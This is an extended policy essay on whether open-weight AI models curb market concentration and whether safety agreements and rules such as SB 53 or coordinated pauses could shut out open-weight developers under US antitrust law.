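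This is good evidence that open weights let many more people take part. But Longpre and colleagues also found signs that the trend was reversing. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if one developer has the whole market and 0.1 if ten developers have equal shares. The index fell steeply after 2022 but began to rise in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together had 14 percent of recent downloads.

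The download counts are also weaker evidence about advanced AI than they seem. Most downloads are of models that don't write text, and many are of small programs that classify sentences or recognize objects in pictures. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), while the mean was 20.8 billion because a few people download enormous models. A download for a hobbyist's image filter can also count the same as one for a bank's main AI system.

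Over the same period, downloads shifted toward models that are less open. Models whose developers had made their training data available accounted for 79 percent of downloads in 2022 but only about 39 percent in 2025. Users can still run a model without access to its training data, but it is harder for them to find out what shaped it.

### How far behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The current gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

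Kimi K3 has come out since then, and Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model had cut the lag from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. His starting figure was higher than Epoch's because they measure the lag differently. He has also pointed out in Interconnects that Epoch's index relies on tests with simple, standardized software, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

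K3's results vary a lot between tests. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's own description of the model, it scored 91.2 on a test of web research, compared with 88.0 for Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, and Fable scored 53.3. That gap might matter to a physicist but not to a law firm that needs a research assistant.

A four-month lag is short for most businesses. A company that needs only the abilities closed models had a year ago has had a suitable open model for about eight months. The lag matters more to people who compete directly with a frontier lab or need protection from whoever has the strongest model, especially if that model is good at something dangerous. These measurements also compare only released models. A closed lab can use a stronger model privately for months before anyone outside can test it, so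 its real lead may be longer.

### Ten chips for the weights alone

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each and the rest at more, which makes the download 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so anyone who wants to run the model on H200s needs twelve of them just to hold the weights.

The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of users. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This saves a lot of computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to be ready.

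| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Hugging Face download, 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 GB | A phone |
| Small language model | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | A laptop |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | At least ten 141 GB chips |

A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer, higher-memory B300 chips can hold K3. To serve many customers, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank, a cloud hosting company. Cloud companies, large businesses, governments and some well-funded universities can afford that. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own machines.

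Everyone else can rent chips by the hour and, like the imagined company in Bangalore, move the weights elsewhere if a cloud provider cuts them off. But a government could pressure the cloud providers too.

People can fully control a model that runs on their laptop, but it is much weaker than frontier models. Lee, Howison and colleagues studied discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models themselves. Its members valued reliability, privacy and freedom from company restrictions on what a model would say. They also complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models performed better. Small models are improving, but for now people have to choose between a model nobody can take from them and one close to the frontier.

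### Seven hosts at one price

If anyone may host an open-weight model, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it. When K3 came out, a million tokens of its output cost $15, compared with $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune. Comparing prices across models doesn't test the effect of competition well, because customers might be paying for differences in quality, and some models use more tokens than others for the same job.

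Comparing companies that host the same weights is more informative. Willison (2026) found in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. Most charged $15 per million output tokens, the same price as Moonshot.

One day's prices are weak evidence, since the hosts had barely started. But K3's licence may keep prices high for longer. A business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that almost every cloud company of this kind exceeds that threshold. Moonshot was also seeking up to 30 percent of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to a Reuters story relayed in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue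 Share From US Cloud Giants*. The companies had not reached an agreement.

Suppose a host needs $10 per million tokens to cover its costs and make a normal profit. If Moonshot takes 30 percent of revenue, the host has to charge $14.29. Hosts that all pay Moonshot this share can compete on speed and reliability, but they can't push the price down to $10.

A developer can therefore publish its weights and still charge most of the companies that sell access to them. The restriction doesn't apply to a manufacturer that runs K3 for its own staff. But Moonshot's talks with the three American clouds also support the argument that distribution stays concentrated, since Outlook Business describes the major clouds as the main route to business customers for companies like Moonshot.

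### Dependence inside the open world

People who run models on their own machines rely on software that someone has to maintain. Much of that software depends on llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023. Meta's first Llama models needed expensive Nvidia hardware, but llama.cpp compressed the weights so that ordinary computers could run them.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traced 7,681 changes to llama.cpp, made up to March 2026, to their contributors where possible. Individuals made about 65 percent of the changes in the early months but about 30 percent by 2026, as companies and the core team did more of the work. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face as employees. Hugging Face already hosted most of the models people wanted to run with llama.cpp, and its engineers had helped write the tools that convert and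 load them.

Lee and colleagues also looked at Vulkan, a standard that lets programs use graphics chips from different makers. Nvidia contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan code before late 2024, but by 2026 it was making about half the changes. One of Nvidia's changes used a feature that works only on its own chips, and another contributor quickly asked whether a version for other makers' chips could follow.

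These numbers show that Nvidia and Hugging Face have influence, but not that either has shut anyone out. A feature that makes Nvidia's chips faster doesn't stop AMD's from working. The study also found code for 17 types of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm, so local AI is more open to other chipmakers than the data-centre market that Nvidia dominates. The licence also lets anyone copy the program and develop it independently, but they would have to find people to do the work. Companies that publish models rarely help, and the median number of changes they made to support their own models was zero.

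In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, by its own count. Before the deal, it had taken investment from rivals such as Google, Amazon, Intel and AMD, and had reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it.

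Under the deal, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will own Hugging Face, the main place where people find open models, and employ the people who maintain llama.cpp. Nvidia also builds open models. It has good reasons to keep Hugging Face open, since every model that people download may help to sell chips. But it could make its own models easier to find, or give AMD's hardware less attention, without obviously breaking its promise. Other sites can still host copies of the weights. Moonshot, for example, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese alternative.

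Dependence on companies for new models may be more serious. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta had stopped publishing its newest models and that Alibaba was offering some of its models only as a service. Meta has since promised to resume open releases, and DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive. Even so, a few companies, most of them Chinese, decide whether there will be another open model near the frontier.

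Chinese labs' reasons for publishing their weights could change. An interviewee in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that US chip controls make open releases more attractive to these labs. A lab without enough chips to serve every customer can still gain influence if other companies run its model. If Moonshot obtained many more chips, it might prefer to keep its weights private, and Chinese officials could also order it to do so.

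If everyone stopped publishing the weights of frontier models, the existing open models would keep working, but a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to sixteen months within a year. Users depend on the goodwill and finances of whoever releases each newer model, which is much the same dependence that open weights were supposed to end.

### The option to leave

Defenders of open weights reply to nearly all of these measurements that an alternative can protect people even if they don't use it. A shop may keep its prices low because customers could easily go to the one across the street, even if few ever do. Alderson makes this argument about AI. He expects that if closed labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for less demanding work.

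He borrows the idea from the theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of competition can make a monopolist behave well. The theory assumes that a competitor can enter and leave without losing much money, and he admits that the opposite is true of training a frontier model. But once somebody has published a model, a customer can switch to it without training anything. The argument therefore works for existing weights, but the supply of future weights remains a problem.

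The threat only partly restrains prices, because a closed lab can still charge the price of the open alternative plus whatever its better quality and service are worth to the customer. If K3 costs $15 and a customer would pay $20 extra for Fable, Anthropic can charge that customer up to $35. If open developers fell further behind, the customer might pay $50 extra, and the maximum would rise to $65. Open weights therefore protect people doing routine work much better than those who need the very best model.

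Some evidence suggests that the threat of customers switching to open models is weak. According to UC Today, a study that Mozilla cites estimates that companies could save $24.8 billion a year by moving to open models. If companies pass up savings that large, closed labs may not have to worry much about losing them. PaperAgent's summary of the OpenRouter study also reports that a 10 percent price cut came with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But customers who ignore a 10 percent difference might still leave if a price quintupled or a lab threatened to cut them off. Some of the estimated savings may also not be real, since a model with similar test scores may do worse at the work a company needs.

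The price of running a model as capable as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. UC Today reports that Mozilla attributes this largely to open-weight releases. They probably helped, but chips and software also improved, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing with each other. The price drop alone doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

A better test would compare what customers paid before and after a strong open model appeared. If K3 was good at coding but poor at some other kind of work, closed labs should have cut prices or offered larger discounts for coding but not for the other work. Researchers would need invoices, because large customers often don't pay the advertised price. They could also compare models with different licences. If several hosts sold a model without owing its developer anything, and its price fell close to the cost of running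 it while K3's didn't, Moonshot's licence terms would be a likely reason for the difference.

Besides price, advocates care about whether open weights stop a lab or a government from using access as leverage. Cloud companies' records from the 19-day Fable 5 shutdown could help answer this by showing how many of Anthropic's customers moved to open models, how much worse their work became, and how many didn't go back when Fable returned. If most customers just waited for Fable, the option to leave protected them less than advocates suppose.

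## Do safety agreements and safety rules shut out rivals?

Open weights protect people only while developers keep publishing good ones. Critics fear that safety agreements and rules will stop these developers by forbidding their releases or making it too hard for them to compete. American antitrust law limits what labs can agree among themselves, but it does very little to stop them from asking Congress to impose the same restrictions.

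### How a court might judge a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. But some agreements between competitors are so likely to be harmful that courts condemn them "per se", without considering any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

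Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn a joint pause outright, because agreeing to stop developing and releasing models is agreeing to limit output. But judges sometimes use the rule of reason instead, either when an arrangement is unfamiliar to them or when a product can't exist unless competitors cooperate. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court recognized that teams can't hold a contest without agreeing on rules. Labs could argue that a pause triggered by failed safety tests is new to the courts. The football argument would help them less, since labs can sell AI without any agreement and a pause would keep products off the market.

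Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country, so an industry couldn't justify restricting competition by claiming it was too dangerous. The case for pacing is similar to the engineers' argument, because its supporters think competition is making labs careless.

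Labs would do better to argue that safety work helps competition. If banks won't buy untested models, for instance, a shared test might bring more sellers and customers into the market. This argument could justify the test, but hardly a year without new models.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought the product. But if the court ruled against the labs, private plaintiffs could recover three times their losses, so a pause that cost customers $1 billion could cost the labs $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials decide not to.

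### Steel, plastic and the right to lobby

Labs could try to reduce this risk by agreeing on a safety standard instead of a pause. For example, three labs could agree not to release any model capable of a certain kind of cyberattack until it has working safeguards. This would still restrict output, but each lab could meet the condition through its own work. A court would probably be more willing to weigh the benefits and harms than it would be with a pause, as courts usually do with product standards.

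But competitors can also use standards to exclude each other. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Steel companies, which made the existing kind, said plastic was a fire hazard. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and won by 394 votes to 390. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could still apply, even though governments routinely adopted the code.

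Closed labs with a majority on an AI standards body could do something similar by approving only models with filters that the developer controls. An outvoted open-weight developer could sue, but the plastic manufacturer waited eight years for the Supreme Court's decision, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then.

The law gives competitors much more freedom when they lobby the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a publicity campaign by railways for laws against the lorries taking their business. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly trying to influence legislation, even if they want to hurt a rival. Judges make an exception for sham campaigns, such as baseless lawsuits meant only to burden a competitor.

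Labs that agreed among themselves to keep open-weight models off the market could therefore owe triple damages. They would normally be immune, however, if they jointly persuaded Congress to ban those models. Antitrust law gives open-weight developers some protection against a cartel, but they have to rely on politics to prevent regulatory capture.

### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines several ways for labs to cooperate, including four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. His analysis suggests roughly this ranking:

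| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing because a law requires it | None | The labs are obeying the law |
| One lab pausing on its own | Low | There is no agreement |
| Testing each other's models and sharing incident reports | Fairly low | Labs can leave out prices and launch plans |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Substantial | One lab's failed test makes the others pause |
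| A direct agreement to pause | Highest | Competitors have agreed to limit output |

The auditor version looks legally safer than a direct agreement because the labs sign nothing with each other, but a court might see little difference if Anthropic failed a test and OpenAI then had to stop work on a similar model. In his later article, Felstead points out that labs need clear commitments, verification and penalties to trust each other enough for a pause to work, but these also create legal danger because they are evidence of an agreement.

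Labs already cooperate in some of the safer ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead would like them to test unreleased models too, although a competitor might learn about launch plans from those tests.

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of some kinds of cooperation before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The act would probably cover joint work on safety tests, but it wouldn't cover a pause because it excludes agreements that restrict what members sell. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow pauses that are temporary, transparent and tied to specific dangers.

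A 2015 cybersecurity law goes further and exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share threat information. Felstead supports a draft bill that would do the same for information about the risks of frontier models. Open-weight developers would have less reason to fear this exemption than one for pauses, since knowing how someone broke a competitor's safeguards doesn't stop anyone from publishing a model.

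The public record shows no agreement among the leading labs on a joint pause. In September their leaders supported Amodei's call within hours, but companies can respond to the same events in similar ways without an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough for an antitrust lawsuit to go ahead.

A company can face antitrust action even for an offer it makes in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, which had used a conference call with analysts to signal to its competitor that both should raise prices. Anthropic has also made competitors a conditional offer, by saying that it would expect to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. But Anthropic made its offer as part of a public argument about policy, and Amodei has asked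 for legal permission to coordinate, which a company trying to form a secret cartel would not do.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a better test of the accusations because it is something a lab has already done. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly. Through the project, it gave a preview version to more than 40 companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. The companies could use it only to find and fix security flaws, and would share what they learned.

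Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project could violate the Sherman Act in two ways. The members might share information that helps them avoid competing with each other. They might also be collectively refusing to deal with companies outside the project, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

In Singh's example, Google could use Mythos to fix flaws in its browser, while a smaller browser company had to wait. When attackers obtained a similar model, the smaller company's browser would be easier for them to break into. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike also had access, but many of its smaller competitors didn't. Singh notes that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and that Anthropic's criteria for choosing members were unclear.

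She suspects that some of the danger may be exaggerated. OpenAI gave a similar warning when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and the large-scale harm it feared never came. That is a reason to check Anthropic's claims. But GPT-2 could barely write a consistent essay, while Anthropic reports that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in a single day. Companies in the project could check many of these findings in their own software.

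Defenders of Glasswing can cite a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by properly sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* doesn't discuss Glasswing, but its analysis suggests that the same reasoning would cover discussions of AI vulnerabilities and defences. It would not necessarily cover discussions of release dates or the pace of development.

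The case for a collective boycott also depends heavily on who chose the members. A company without a monopoly can generally decide whom to sell to, so the case is weak if Anthropic alone chose them. It is much stronger if Google or CrowdStrike helped decide to keep a competitor out. Anthropic's public explanation can't settle which of these happened, but emails and meeting notes could.

Glasswing therefore does little to support the claim that the labs formed a cartel, since most of its members don't sell frontier models and nobody has shown that they agreed to limit anything. It better supports the narrower complaint that restricted release gave large companies a security advantage over smaller ones, whatever Anthropic intended. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but still reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. Publishing the weights would have removed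 the large companies' advantage, but also given the model to attackers before anyone had fixed the flaws.

Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge its plans. The department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate. The department could ask how long the members would have exclusive access to Mythos and how Anthropic would stop them from using it to improve their other products.

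AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* repeats an argument from Bloomberg Law that labs cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A lab that helps set a safety threshold may influence when a competitor can release its next model. AI Central describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as bound by a web of mutual obligations. That seems exaggerated, since each company's main public commitments are its own policies, which it can change without the others' permission.

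The labs also have financial ties that don't depend on safety agreements. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. An investor that profits from a competitor's success has less reason to compete with it. Anyone investigating whether competition in AI is weak should examine these investments as closely as Project Glasswing.

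### Sharing information about distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft, to help each other detect distillation by Chinese developers. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so if the project works, future open-weight models may be weaker or cost more to train.

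The labs have a reasonable defence. The distillation attempts they were looking for violated their terms of service, and a White House memo accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. Warning another lab about such accounts is much like warning it about hackers. But if the labs agreed on which legitimate customers to refuse, or decided together that nobody could use their models to build a competitor, their cooperation would look more like a boycott.

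This is the clearest example so far of closed labs acting together in a way that could hurt open-weight developers. Amodei defends restrictions on distillation as a safety measure, though the labs' cooperation isn't a safety agreement in the sense of a promise to test or delay models. The restrictions also protect his company's revenue. Investigators would need to see what information the labs exchanged and how they used it.

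### The missing guidelines

From 2000 until 2024, US antitrust agencies had guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

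The leading AI labs would probably have been too large for the 20 percent zone. They might have fit the research zone, depending on how many worked together. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), counted at least five frontier labs in March. If there were exactly five, a project between two would have left three competitors, while a project with all five would have left none. Strong open-weight developers outside the project might also have counted as competitors, so their presence could have made cooperation among closed labs less suspicious.

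The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), they gave several reasons, including that the guidelines did not reflect newer case law, did not cover AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in law. ICLE, a law and economics centre, disputes the last reason, arguing that the guidelines' safety zones never gave companies immunity and only described arrangements very unlikely to do harm.

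On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should issue new guidelines. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained that the withdrawal of the earlier guidelines had left millions of businesses without guidance. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, proposed that the agencies presume genuine AI research ventures to be good for competition if the companies limit them to work such as research and testing. AI Central reported over the summer that the comment period had ended in May and that the agencies had not yet issued replacement guidelines.

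Mondaq describes new antitrust guidance as under consideration. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern could get a meeting, and he pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model. Antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for new guidance in mid-November.

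Most of these experts opposed an exemption from antitrust law. One noted that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if officials started to weigh safety against competition, other companies would ask them to consider all sorts of political goals. That expert preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

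Officials from both parties have also been sceptical. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, his Democratic predecessor, wrote that AI companies had no exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, so companies don't need an exemption for it. Miller, a lawyer in private practice, also thinks the labs have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

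The labs' own lawyers seem more worried. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame the lawyers for the lack of cooperation. This may well be true, since lawyers have good reason to avoid a risk of triple damages. But the employees said this off the record, and a lab that wants an exemption benefits if people believe it needs one. The lawyers have also allowed some cooperation, including the labs' tests of each other's models, Project Glasswing and the work on distillation.

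New guidelines would only partly reassure them, because private companies and states could still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. The lawsuit is not evidence that the accusation is true, but if a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could obtain internal documents that the public has never seen.

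### What AI policy experts feared in 2024

Regulatory capture is harder to investigate because companies can legally try to influence the government, and officials often need their expertise. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call something capture only if industry influenced a policy and the policy harms the public interest, so persuading Congress to pass a good law doesn't count.

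Researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked in research or civil society, and two were current or former congressional staffers. They excluded people who worked at companies developing general-purpose AI. The researchers gave each expert a list of ways industry could influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
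|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings with officials | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Influence through status or expertise | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Some of this influence is easy to miss. When a company publishes its own safety policy, officials may treat it as the natural starting point for a law. The researchers give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. One expert thought large companies might want the government to make their existing practices compulsory, because competitors would then have to pay for changes the large companies had already made. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs.

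But most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One thought AI companies weren't yet making enough money to care about regulatory barriers. The other said such barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost billions of dollars. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured at the time.

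The study can't show how common capture is, because its sample was small and not random, and the study recorded experts' beliefs about companies' influence rather than their actual influence. Its findings are also old. Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly since 2024, so the argument that AI companies have no profitable position to defend no longer holds. The argument about training costs has become stronger, at least for companies trying to train a frontier model from scratch.

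Open-weight companies can capture policy too. Wei and colleagues report that Mistral, a French developer known for open-weight models, sought an exemption from requirements in the EU's AI Act with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior French official. If the exemption left the public exposed to serious risks, this would fit their definition of capture.

### Who the rules cover

California provides the best test of whether an enacted safety law excludes open weights. Its first major attempt, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have needed a way to shut down all the copies they controlled. They could also have remained responsible for some versions that other people had modified cheaply, which alarmed supporters of open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill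 in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might be dangerous too.

A year later he signed SB 53, which is much lighter. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of the heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These larger companies have to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and explain how they deal with them. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

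| Measure | Who faces the heaviest duties | Likely difficulty for open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above cost and compute thresholds | Responsibility for some modified versions |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Showing how they manage risks after release |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Companies with very large revenues and AI spending | Obtaining a licence |

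SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models, but a developer can comply with it and still publish its weights. The law doesn't require anyone to monitor customers, withdraw a model or get the government's approval. Developers have to protect only unreleased weights from theft, so this duty doesn't prevent publication. They must also report serious safety incidents. An open-weight developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer, but the reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers it.

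Some powerful open-weight models may not reach the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Researchers often estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so by this estimate Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion to train its Qwen3 models. Further training after the initial run would also count, so K3 isn't necessarily exempt. Still, a rule based on compute can miss an efficient model close to the frontier, which should worry safety advocates more than open-weight developers.

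The FRONTIER Act could have a much larger effect because the government can refuse a licence. Its size limits would exempt most start-ups but not a company like Meta. Meta could still publish its weights if it only had to test the model, but probably not if it had to show that it could always stop misuse.

### Money on both sides

Closed labs have been divided over regulation, whereas one would expect them to support it together if it mainly protected them from competition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI had asked him to let companies comply through federal or European commitments instead. The year before, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic gave the amended bill only cautious support.

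Their political donations are similarly divided. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brockman was acting as an individual, but it would be strange for him to spend so much opposing safety rules if they were supposed to enrich his company.

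The donations are evidence against a common plan among the closed labs to regulate open weights out of existence, but they don't rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part. A rule can help one closed lab and hurt another, especially if the first already does what the rule requires. Anthropic might also support regulation because it makes the company look responsible next to its competitors. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies sometimes support rules for this kind of reason.

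Companies' public statements are also an unreliable guide to what they want. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that publicly supported AI regulation were much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against regulation, and the study cites an estimate that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. If labs call for strict rules in public while quietly weakening them, the result may be too little regulation, whereas critics who accuse labs of using strict rules as a barrier to entry worry about too much.

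The labs seem more united in wanting permission to coordinate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together. Companies that sincerely wanted a lawful slowdown would need to ask, so the request doesn't prove a bad motive. But a broad exemption would remove one of the few protections against the cartel that critics fear.

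### What happened after Europe's privacy law

SB 53 is too recent to show how safety laws affect competition over several years. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence about how companies react to new rules. It applies to businesses of almost every size that handle people's data.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the law's effect in "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023). They tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer of these companies for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the largest companies, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, which would be a rise from 0.100 to 0.117 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman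 index. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to others.

The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study is therefore weaker evidence for permanent exclusion than people sometimes suggest. Another study, "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps", found more lasting damage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps. The number of new apps fell by about half.

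Small app developers had to worry about the GDPR, but small AI companies are usually far below the thresholds in SB 53, California's AI safety law. It therefore makes little sense to predict that SB 53 will make a third of AI start-ups disappear. The GDPR also affected markets that were fairly cheap to enter, whereas training a frontier model already costs billions.

The reaction of websites may apply better to AI. They had to choose suppliers without knowing exactly how regulators would enforce the law, and big companies looked safer. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way. Anthropic can give it testing documents, a contract and a company to hold responsible, while a bank that downloads an open-weight model may have to do the compliance work itself. Even a law that exempts open-weight developers could therefore push their customers towards closed labs.

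### Testing the accusations

The public evidence doesn't show that closed labs have formed a cartel. They have talked publicly about slowing down and asked for permission to coordinate, but nobody has produced an agreement to limit output. To prove one, investigators would look for messages about launch dates, training budgets or which lab should pause first. They could also look at how quickly the models improve. In March Baasch saw labs overtaking each other every week. If they all slowed down at once and cut spending, with no new law or shared technical problem to explain it, it would be more likely that they had an agreement.

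The evidence that labs influence safety rules is stronger than the evidence that they have captured them. SB 53 makes some of Anthropic's existing practices compulsory, but it leaves open-weight developers free to publish their weights. Earlier drafts of the bill, with the companies' suggested changes, could show who asked for which threshold or exemption. Comparing companies' private letters to lawmakers with their public statements would help show whether the companies are sincere, though not whether their interests have biased them.

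Critics' most convincing accusation is that safety rules can shut out open weights, when they apply it to particular rules. A rule requiring developers to withdraw published models would shut out open weights, but SB 53 contains no such requirement. Glasswing and the work on distillation show that labs can also disadvantage others without a law, but nobody has measured how much business the excluded companies lost.

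Researchers could measure a law's effect by counting near-frontier open-weight releases before and after it takes effect, and by comparing developers above and below its thresholds. But so few companies make these models that a change of mind at Meta could look like the effect of regulation. Purchasing records from banks and hospitals would provide a larger sample. If these customers switched from open to closed models soon after a new law and gave compliance as their reason, that would be good evidence of exclusion, even if every open-weight developer were still in business.

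## Is concentration or wide release the greater danger?

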